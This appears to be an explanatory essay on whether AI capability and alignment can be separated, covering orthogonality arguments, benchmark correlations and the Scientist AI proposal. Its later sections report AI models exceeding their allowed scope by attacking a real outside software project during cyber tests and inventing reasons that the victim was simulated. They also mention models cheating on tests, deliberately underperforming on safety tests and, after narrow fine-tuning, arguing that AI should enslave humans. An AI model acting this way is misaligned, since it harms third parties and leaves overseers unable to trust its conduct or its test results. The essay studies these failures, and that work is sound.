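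Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates a weak form of the claim from a strong one. In the weak form, for any level of intelligence and any tractable goal, an agent could exist that has that intelligence and pursues that goal. (Making the number of apples on a table both odd and even is not a tractable goal.) In the strong form, pursuing the goal also adds no complications to the agent beyond those of working out how to achieve it. If aliens paid people a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake should be able to reason the same way, without any odd gaps in its understanding.

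Neither form shows that a system can keep its goals while it learns, because both are about which agents could exist, while separability is about what happens to one agent over time. Even if a novice scheduling program and an expert one could both have the goal of running safe crossings, training the novice might produce an expert with some other goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related criticism, that the arguments establish only a very weak claim about possibility and that "orthogonality" was a poor name for it.

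The strong form of the orthogonality thesis comes closer to what separability requires. Yudkowsky accepts that this form would be in doubt if agents had special difficulty ensuring that they kept pursuing their goals. Even if it is true, builders would still need a training method that improves an agent's knowledge without changing its goal.

We have reason to expect capable agents to protect their goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and can predict that he would kill them after taking the pill. But this argument applies only to agents that can foresee a change to their goals and prevent it, which a system in the middle of training usually can't do.

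Bostrom also lists exceptions, including one about limited capacity. If part of a goal takes a lot of storage and is unlikely ever to matter, an agent has a reason to delete it. For example, a ferry program might drop a long set of rules about river ice to make room for better wind forecasts. It would then pursue its remaining goals more effectively, but its goals would have changed slightly.

### The cost of keeping goals separate

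The easiest way to keep knowledge and goals apart is to build them as separate parts. A world model predicts the result of each action, a reward function rates those results, and a planner picks the action whose predicted result has the highest rating. Engineers can then replace the world model without changing the reward function.

*Orthogonality is expensive* argues that this design wastes capacity. A system that can switch to any goal must store information irrelevant to its current goal and plan from scratch instead of using good learned habits. Many systems therefore learn directly which action is best in each situation. A ferry program of this kind might learn to run the short timetable whenever the barometer falls. That rule combines a fact about the weather with a judgment about how much risk is worth taking, and the program doesn't record the two separately.

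The essay distinguishes orthogonality in design (engineers could build a system for any goal) from orthogonality at runtime (a finished system could switch goals). It argues only about the second. As one commenter objected, the original orthogonality thesis was about what is possible, so high resource requirements don't refute it. Those requirements do matter for separability, because they give builders with little capacity a reason to merge the parts. MuZero is an intermediate case, because its model and planner are separate but its model is specialized for one goal.

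### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, proposed the *obliqueness thesis* in 2024, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's goals without making all agents' goals the same. She rejects two other views. One is that intelligence and goals are fully independent, which a graph would show as two axes at right angles. The other is that all sufficiently intelligent agents come to want the same things, which would put their goals along a single diagonal. On Taylor's view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that converge as they get smarter and values that stay fixed.

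Her first argument is about limited computation. In the standard ideal, an agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule and picks the action with the highest expected *utility*, a number for how good each outcome is. No real agent can do all those calculations, and agents with little intelligence will often fall far short of the ideal. For example, a simple program might prefer crossing a river in the morning to crossing at noon, noon to evening, and evening to morning. It would pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it started. A smarter version should detect the loop and drop one of the three preferences, but facts about the river don't determine which.

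Taylor supports this with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements when there isn't time to prove them. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. The method's probabilities for these change as it computes for longer, but nothing forces them towards one correct answer. Taylor suspects that values behave similarly. They change with reflection, so they aren't independent of intelligence, but two agents needn't end up with the same ones.

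One reader objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, so a limited agent's goals don't have to be tractable. Taylor replied that some goals require understanding. For example, an animal that can't do mathematics can't value mathematical beauty. That reply is fair, but it shows only that an agent can't have a goal it can't represent, not that learning changes the goals it already has. The argument is therefore strongest for agents whose preferences are confused, because a program with a simple, consistent goal has no loop in its preferences to repair.

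### Swapping beliefs for goals

Taylor's second argument is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and goals. Suppose calm and windy days are equally likely, and the ferry program chooses between a full timetable, a short one and none at all. An altered program would make the same choices if it gave windy days twice as much weight but halved every utility on those days. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, it would put the chance of wind at 2/3 and of calm at 1/3.

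| Timetable | Utility if calm (both) | Utility if windy (original) | Utility if windy (altered) | Expected utility (original) | Expected utility (altered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 12 | −8 | −4 | 2 | 1.33 |
| Short | 6 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each expected utility for the altered program is two thirds of the original, so both programs rank the timetables in the same order. This holds for any set of timetables, because doubling a day's weight and halving its utilities leaves their product unchanged, and rescaling the probabilities multiplies every expected utility by the same number. Someone who saw only their choices could never tell the programs apart. Taylor infers that if an agent's beliefs change as it gets smarter, we shouldn't expect to find a separate set of values that stays the same. She considers this argument weaker than her argument from limited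 computation.

If the utilities stand for money, the altered program gives a dollar half as much utility on a windy day as on a calm one, so its utility depends on the state of the world as well as on the outcome. Taylor writes the new utility as a function of the outcome alone, which works only if each outcome includes enough detail to identify the state of the world, as "losing eight dollars in a gale" does.

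Requiring utility to depend only on the outcome, narrowly described, would rule out the altered program and, with enough choices to observe, make the probabilities unique. But choices can't confirm that this requirement holds, as Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. In one example, two currencies trade one for one if an event happens, but one is worth half as much as the other if it doesn't. An observer who assumes that the first currency always has the same value to a person might conclude that she gives the event a 50% chance. Assuming this about the second currency instead would lead to a different probability, such as one third.

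The catch leaves standing the claim that choices alone don't determine beliefs and goals, but it weakens what Taylor infers from that claim, because builders can look at more than choices. If both programs publish forecasts, the altered one will give a 67% chance of wind when wind comes on half of all days, and the error will show up under any strictly proper scoring rule. Baccelli mentions verbal reports as another source of evidence. Many theorists also accept that choices can reveal beliefs when an agent can influence which state occurs, but Taylor's construction excludes such influence.

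A more basic problem is that the two programs behave identically. Redescribing a program's beliefs and goals doesn't change what it pursues, so the example doesn't show new knowledge changing a goal.

Abram Demski had earlier described a more general way to mix probability and value in *Probability is real and value is complex*. A traveller chooses between a left and a right path in one of two equally likely worlds. In Left World, the left path is worth 1 and the right path −1. In Right World, the right path is worth 0.5 and the left path −0.5. Going left has the higher expected value, 0.25 against −0.25. Demski plots each event as an arrow, with its probability along one axis and its probability times its value along the other, then rotates all the arrows by 30 degrees. Going left is still the better choice, but the probability of being in Left World is now about 25% if the traveller goes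 left and about 69% if they go right, as if the choice were evidence about which world it is.

Some readers found this illuminating, while others thought it was a mathematical trick. One preferred to derive probabilities from consistency rules for beliefs and bring in utility afterwards, which keeps probability and utility separate. That seems more useful for a system whose forecasts builders can check against the actual weather. If the system treated its own choice of path as evidence about the world when forecasting, builders could find the mistake in a record of past journeys.

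### When a better theory replaces the terms of a goal

Taylor's third argument is about *ontology*, the set of things and categories in an agent's world model. A goal has to refer to something in that set. As agents learn, they replace crude categories with more realistic ones, and the old goal may have no exact counterpart in the new model. Taylor's example is humans, whose desires for things like food and social acceptance evolved long before anyone knew physics.

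If the new model only adds detail, the goal can stay the same, because a program can recover the old reports from the new ones and keep using them. The scheduling program could have kept its goal this way.

Cases are harder when the old category was partly wrong. Suppose the program's goal is never to sail in a storm, and its old model classifies any day with dark cloud and thunder as a storm. A better model shows that some thundery days have no dangerous wind and that violent gusts sometimes come from a clear sky. The program could keep the old definition and sail into those gusts, or it could redefine "storm" as dangerous wind, which is presumably what the operator had in mind. Weather records can't determine whether the program's goal was to avoid storms as the old model defined them or to avoid dangerous wind.

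Taylor knows of no satisfactory general method for translating goals between ontologies, and doubts that one exists. A commenter replied that the failures so far are only weak evidence, and that someone may still find a method that works for any pair of ontologies. Taylor answered that one could measure how much each translation distorts the old goal and choose the one that distorts it least, but that choosing the measure would itself express a preference. If different learners tend to find the same natural abstractions, large distortions should be rare, at least for goals that refer to those abstractions.

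This is the strongest of the three arguments on whether knowledge can grow without changing the system's goals. It describes a specific way learning can force a choice about goals, even in a consistent agent. But the agent doesn't have to make that choice itself. It could ask the ferry operator, or the operator could have said in advance that the rule was meant to protect passengers.

Nobody knows how large such effects are. Taylor guesses, very roughly, that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, which would make them almost diagonal, while one reader suggested 60 degrees. Taylor admits it isn't clear what the angle would measure.

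### Goals too large for the system that has them

A more direct argument against the orthogonality thesis, from 2026, uses the slogan that beliefs are chosen to serve goals. It distinguishes an agent's *revealed* goal, which an outside observer infers from what the agent reliably brings about, from its *internal* goals, which the agent represents in its own world model. A worm with 302 neurons can avoid heat, but it can't have the internal goal of getting a good job because it has no concept of a job. More intelligence doesn't fully remove this limit, because an agent is always smaller than the world it is part of and some concepts won't fit in its world model.

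The next part of the argument is an analogy with evolution. Evolution favoured animals that spread their genes, but animals want food, warmth and company. These wants developed together with the animals' pictures of the world because the combination helped them reproduce. If training shapes AI systems in the same way, their beliefs and goals should also develop together, and only some combinations should occur.

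One reply is that the thesis already allows for this. A goal that an agent can't even represent is intractable for it, and the strong form excludes difficulty that comes from the goal itself. Bostrom's caveat about memory makes much the same exception. The worm example also shows only that a small system has fewer possible goals, not that its existing goals change when it learns more.

Another critic doubted that language models develop beliefs to match their goals as people do. A model that had learned to cheat on its tests might justify the cheating by claiming to be a security consultant one time and an overly literal genie the next, using whichever story was convenient.

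The argument for optimism is that selection narrows the range of agents that builders are likely to get. This makes the agents easier to predict, but the range could narrow to agents with bad goals. How training shapes knowledge and behavior together is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun to test it on language models.

### Training text and conduct

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model selected questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

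The comparison runs help to separate a change in knowledge from a change in goals. In one, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class, and the model's answers to other questions stayed normal. The change in conduct in the main experiment therefore came from the implied motive, not from learning to write insecure code.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned only when the marker was present. The model's stored knowledge was the same with or without the marker, so the same knowledge can support very different behavior.

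*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a feature inside a language model associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening or weakening this feature changed how often the model misbehaved, and a few hundred examples of good conduct restored normal behaviour. These results suggest that a language model learns about many kinds of character from its original training text, and that narrow training changes which one it acts out. If so, something goal-like changed while most of the model's knowledge stayed the same.

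*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether information about AI changes how a model behaves. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying how much of the training text discussed the behavior of AI systems. Adding documents about AI behaving badly made the models more misaligned on the researchers' tests, while adding documents about AI behaving well cut the misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

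These documents describe what AI systems do, so they seem to add knowledge. They also changed behavior, probably because a language model acts by predicting what the assistant in a conversation would do next. For such a system, a belief about how AI assistants behave works much like a goal, while a fact about the tides wouldn't.

The experiment doesn't show whether the models acquired lasting aims or only different expectations about the role they were playing. A better test would be to train a model on text meant to change only its beliefs about AI in general or only its own behavior, then measure both. If its beliefs changed but its behavior didn't, the two would be separable at least to that extent.

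### A predictor designed to have no goals

The Scientist AI proposal is meant to avoid the problem by building a predictor that never acquires goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original plan, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, meaning ways of acting on the world. The aim is a system that has intelligence but lacks the other two. Researchers could use it to speed up science, or as a guardrail around AI systems that act.

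The plan became more detailed in 2026. In January, Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reported that Bengio's new research had changed his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". In July, his nonprofit LawZero announced a formal safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The case itself is by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, and describes three stages:

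1. **Labelling the data.** Software turns every source into statements of two kinds. Direct measurements, program outputs and proofs count as facts. Everything else becomes a record that somebody claimed something. If a harbourmaster writes that the river never freezes, the data records that the harbourmaster wrote it, along with the date and place of publication.
2. **Training the predictor.** The target is the probability that Bayes' rule would give each statement, starting from a broad prior and a fixed set of data. Whenever the data contains a claim, the system must also estimate whether the claim is true. It therefore has to model the river as well as what people write about it. A component called the Explainer suggests intermediate statements, and the predictor estimates how likely each one is.
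3. **Checking the answers.** Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm. Above a set threshold, it gives no answer.

The labelling is directly relevant to the experiments with training text. A story about an AI that deceives its owners would enter the data as a record that someone wrote it. Predicting that record would require modelling why people write such stories, but it would not require continuing the story in the AI's voice.

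The other safeguard is *consequence invariance*. Training can penalize the predictor for being wrong about the future, but it must never favour one version of the predictor because of the effects of its answers. For example, developers couldn't keep the version whose forecasts led to the fullest ferries. They could record what happened after a forecast and include it in the data for a later model.

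Bengio and colleagues don't claim that training can never produce a dangerous predictor. They prove a limit on the probability:

*P*(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*.

Bengio and colleagues group possible predictors by their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if at most one predictor in a million in any group were dangerous and training made them at most 100 times as common, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be no more than 1 in 10,000. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that *C* is small because nothing in training rewards such answers, but they don't measure either quantity.

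Their toy example shows what consequence invariance rules out and what it allows. A marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Left and right are otherwise interchangeable. The condition requires any pull on the marker at position 3 to have an equal and opposite pull at position −3. A predictor that meets it can't steer the marker towards position 5 from both 3 and −3, because it would have to pull right at both, but it could still steer the marker towards 0.

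The proposal is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling software must achieve but don't provide a complete algorithm for it. The safety argument covers only the predictor, so a larger system that uses the predictor's forecasts to choose actions could still be dangerous. Some critics add that the Scientist AI may come too late to matter, because leading AI systems are improving so quickly and are so expensive to match.

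### What limited capacity means for the Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues require only that the training loss be lowest when every probability matches the Bayesian one. Many losses meet that requirement, just as there are many strictly proper scoring rules, and a predictor with limited capacity will make different errors depending on which loss it is trained with. A predictor with no goals of its own can therefore still be more useful for some purposes than for others.

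A predictor used as a guardrail could let a dangerous action through if it underestimates the risk of a flood as badly as one of the valley's two candidate models did. This would be an honest mistake due to limited data or computation, not deception, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude such mistakes from their safety argument. They recommend using cautious margins, and giving no answer when the error could be large. They also argue that overconfident answers become rare with enough training, but they mean rare as a share of the questions people ask, and the few overconfident answers might include those about an unusual catastrophe.

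Builders could respond by giving errors about floods more weight in training. This seems consistent with the spirit of consequence invariance, because the extra weight rewards accuracy about floods and not any particular outcome. The formal condition is stricter, requiring the training loss to stay the same when two futures that are interchangeable under the prior are swapped. Suppose next year's random variation in water level has the same distribution at two river gauges. Read literally, the condition would forbid weighting errors about one gauge more heavily than errors about the other, even if a town lies just downstream of the first. Bengio and colleagues call the condition strong and acknowledge that they may eventually want to relax it.

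## Whether capability and alignment can be measured and advanced separately

The Scientist AI is still a proposal, but developers have released dozens of language models, so researchers can check whether the more capable ones also behave better. The answer depends partly on how they define capability and alignment.

Capability usually means how well a system performs tasks. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) limit "general capabilities" to such things as accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on typical tasks, because no system can do well on every mathematically definable task. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment in practical terms as whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. Capability and alignment also need different evidence.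 *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) explains that capability research shows what a system can do, usually on average, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make it do, even in the worst case.

Capability and alignment overlap under some definitions. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* points out that people who build a chess program intend it to win. If alignment means doing what the builders intend, a program that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned.

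People who say that capability and alignment are separate may be making any of three claims:

- They are different properties, so a system could have one without the other.
- They vary independently across models, so knowing how capable a model is tells you nothing about how aligned it is.
- Work on one need not advance the other.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, height and weight are different properties, and an adult can gain weight without growing taller, but taller people tend to be heavier. The orthogonality thesis supports only the claim that capability and alignment are different properties. The other two claims need evidence from real models.

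### The first systematic test

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested in *Safetywashing* whether safety scores vary independently of capability. They took 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. As each model's capability score, they used the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varied most from model to model. It accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the scores. For example, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and the much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

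Next they ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. In the table, a higher score always means safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse on safety.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
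| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving good answers in conversation (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting "jailbreak" prompts written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding ethical violations in text-adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.53 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

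For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure capability. A company could therefore engage in what they call "safetywashing" by training a bigger model, scoring higher on these benchmarks and advertising the result as progress on safety.

The negative correlations are also evidence against independence. More capable chat models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear, so higher capability predicted worse behaviour. Only the benchmarks in the middle of the table are close to independent of capability.

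A high correlation doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing, because companies that can afford larger models may also spend more on making them behave well. That spending can't fully explain the correlation, though, because TruthfulQA scores also correlated with capability (0.70) among base models, which hadn't had the further training that turns a model into a chat assistant.

Whether a safety property appears separate from capability can depend on the score used to measure it. Calibration, for instance, seems to be a safety property, since a model with accurate confidence estimates can warn users when it is unsure. Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with calibration as measured by the Brier score, but only 0.20 when they measured calibration error alone. The Brier score also rewards confident forecasts when they are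 justified. Suppose one model gives every event a 50% chance, another always says 90% or 10%, and both are perfectly calibrated. Both have zero calibration error, but their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. The second model scores better only because it distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones.

### Later comparisons

*PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their tendency to act dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation. Safety had a correlation of only about 0.10 with a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This seems to support the independence of safety from capability more strongly than *Safetywashing* did, but only if LMArena ratings measure capability. *Safetywashing* had classed LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena, as an *alignment* benchmark, and found that it had a correlation of 0.62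 with capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' knowledge using a mix of two tests, MMLU and GPQA. Knowledge correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks. Its correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 when the paper extended the comparison to 40. The estimates are uncertain enough that this change may be due to chance.

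Models with similar knowledge can behave very differently. Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B both scored about 33% on GPQA. On AgentHarm, which gives models harmful tasks, Mixtral met 76% of the criteria for completing the tasks and Haiku met 19%. Wang and colleagues found that safety differed between developers' models even after they adjusted for knowledge. With only a few models from each developer, some differences would appear by chance, but the pattern suggests that safety depends on a developer's choices as well as a model's ability.

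Models can also get good safety scores for the wrong reasons. AgentHarm counts a harmful task as avoided if the model tries and fails. Llama 3.1 8B was rated safest, with a score of 0.89, but it was also one of the least knowledgeable models in the comparison, so incompetence may explain part of its result. In another benchmark, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a better headline score than five of the 21 models tested.

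Refusal rates have a similar weakness, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), some recent work therefore counts helpfulness as part of a safe answer. This better describes what people want, but it also makes the safety score depend partly on capability.

Small samples also make correlations unreliable. Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between scores on AgentHarm and recognizing harmless records on R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. *Safetywashing* covers only 26 models, many from the same families, so its moderate correlations are less reliable than its extreme ones.

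Alignment may not be a single quantity that can be compared with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability generally ranked models in similar orders, while those labelled with the same safety concept did not. The paper doesn't treat this as proof that the safety benchmarks are badly made, since a concept such as fairness may have several parts. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from *Safetywashing* and found that many of the benchmarks that didn't correlate with capability didn't correlate with one another either, apart from three jailbreak tests.

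### Knowing that an action is harmful

In *Safetywashing*, models that recognized moral norms better didn't generally behave better in the tests of conduct. A stronger test compares a single model's statements about an action with whether it takes that action.

AISI had reason to do this after an incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real, unrelated software project during a test of hacking skills. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with internet access on and its usual cyber safeguards off. AISI says the attempted attack caused no real-world harm.

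Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it continue. When asked with about four additions, it usually said that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. When allowed to continue with all 16, it still carried on the attack in all 25 runs.

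An explicit instruction not to attack had much more effect, reducing attacks to three runs in 25. The instruction therefore changed the model's conduct in most runs, while information about who would be harmed changed only its answers. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the size of the gap depends on the question. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models. They also note that all the tests involved cybersecurity exercises, which may not represent other work, and that the models sometimes suspected the environment was simulated. The researchers also had to rely on the models' own reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

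It is also unclear what the model believed while it was attacking. It often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use them. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped the model finish its task.

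If they are right, the failure was partly one of prediction, because the model's task seems to have distorted its picture of the world. A system's goals can therefore affect its beliefs, as well as the reverse. Better knowledge of who the maintainer was would then not be enough, because the model could find reasons to discount it.

A second set of tests shows how limited capability can hide misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues gave eight models 100 simulated exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while four others did so in 1% or less. But one of those four, GPT-5.5, mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone further.

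More capability can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to recognize that they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

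### Methods that improve both

A system can't do what people want without some idea of what they want. If the ferry operator tells a scheduling program to avoid upsetting passengers, the program needs a model of what upsets them. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out more generally that improving an agent's world model makes the agent more capable and can also make it less likely to cause unintended consequences.

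Training on people's preferences also affects both alignment and capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer competent answers, so a model trained to please them when it summarizes, answers questions or writes code may also get better at those tasks. *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of *debate*, in which AI systems argue with each other before a judge. OpenAI researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to align AI with human goals, but it also improved accuracy at classifying images.

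A model can also score high for following human preferences mainly because it is capable. *Safetywashing* reports that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, even though developers train chat models specifically to give answers that people like.

But helpfulness training doesn't improve every ability. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, and Chen and Jumelet found that post-training made models worse at grammar. A study that measured only usefulness to chat users would miss both losses.

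These examples show that alignment work often advances capability, but not that it must. Hendrycks and Mazeika measured *anomaly detection*, which means noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers are usually better at this, but some methods improve it without substantially raising accuracy.

Knowledge relevant to biological weapons correlated more strongly with capability than anything else in the table above, yet O'Brien and colleagues removed much of it by filtering the training data, with no measured loss of unrelated abilities. A strong correlation across existing models can therefore reflect how developers usually build them, and a developer who tries to separate the correlated properties may succeed.

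### Favouring safety relative to capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater intelligence can make AI either safer or more dangerous, and that many others are already working to increase it. They therefore advise safety researchers to concentrate on improving safety by more than it would have improved anyway. Before claiming success, researchers should measure a method's effect on both a safety score and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. The most cautious researchers would choose methods with almost no effect on capability.

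*Safetywashing* also recommends that researchers prioritize problems that growth won't solve over safety properties that already improve as models grow. This is a sensible starting point, but a high correlation shows only that the average score improves. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* argues, we learn more about a system's safety from the 0.1% of cases it fails than from the 99.9% it passes.

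Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that there are many neglected problems to work on now, and that safety researchers can use the capabilities that others develop. Another objection is that a company with good motives should race to build powerful AI first. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone could reliably keep such a lead, and think extra resources might do more good in safety research.

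*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* instead favours speeding up the abilities that help with alignment research, and argues that any side effects on general capability are small compared with the benefits. It also holds that current models are aligned enough for ordinary capability work to make them more useful to alignment researchers. The AISI replays are a reason to be careful with that premise, since a model that finds excuses to finish a hacking exercise might do the same in a safety experiment. Still, the argument could hold for tasks whose results people can check easily.

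Hendrycks and Mazeika speak loosely of improving a "safety-capabilities ratio", but the ratio depends on the units used. Suppose one method raises a safety score from 80% to 84% and a capability score from 50% to 51%. A second method, tested on other benchmarks, raises safety from 50% to 55% and capability from 90% to 91%. If gains are measured in percentage points, the ratios are 4 and 5, so the second method looks better. If they are measured as the share of errors removed, the ratios are 10 and 1, so the first looks better.

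A method with a good ratio can also be harmful if it leaves less time for safety research that has to happen in sequence, however many people work on it. For example, it might save hundreds of researchers a year of safety work each but bring dangerous systems three years closer.

Demanding no effect on capability at all would avoid some of these difficulties, but it would also rule out most efforts to give AI a better understanding of what people want, including some that reduce the risk of accidents.

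### Which capability?

All of this advice treats capability as a single quantity, which makes it easier to measure but hides a choice about which skills count. The first principal component gives most weight to whatever the chosen benchmarks have in common. Suppose several weather models take two rain tests that give identical results and one wind test, and that skill at forecasting wind is unrelated to skill at forecasting rain. The first component then accounts for two thirds of the variance and gives wind no weight. A model could lose the skill at forecasting wind that the ferry operator needs, and its "general capability" score would not fall.

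The benchmarks in *Safetywashing* overlap much more than that, so its score captures something broad. But it leaves out 29.2% of the variance, and other benchmarks could have produced a different ranking. Hendrycks and Mazeika's definition has the same limitation, because somebody has to decide which tasks are typical.

This matters for limited world models because developers can use extra capacity to improve different capabilities. A ferry program might use it to predict where swimmers are, or to find weaknesses in the harbour's computer system. Both uses improve capability, but they affect safety very differently. If researchers reported both gains as one number, a policy of avoiding capability improvements would discourage them equally.

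It is also unclear whether the parts of alignment can be advanced separately. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes doing tasks reliably, showing good social judgment and avoiding AI takeover, and discusses whether progress on one aim could hinder another. For example, a model that understands its own situation better might make fewer careless mistakes but might also find it easier to underperform deliberately on safety tests. The paper leaves this for future experiments. Testing it would require measuring mistakes and deliberate underperformance separately, before and after the same change to a model.
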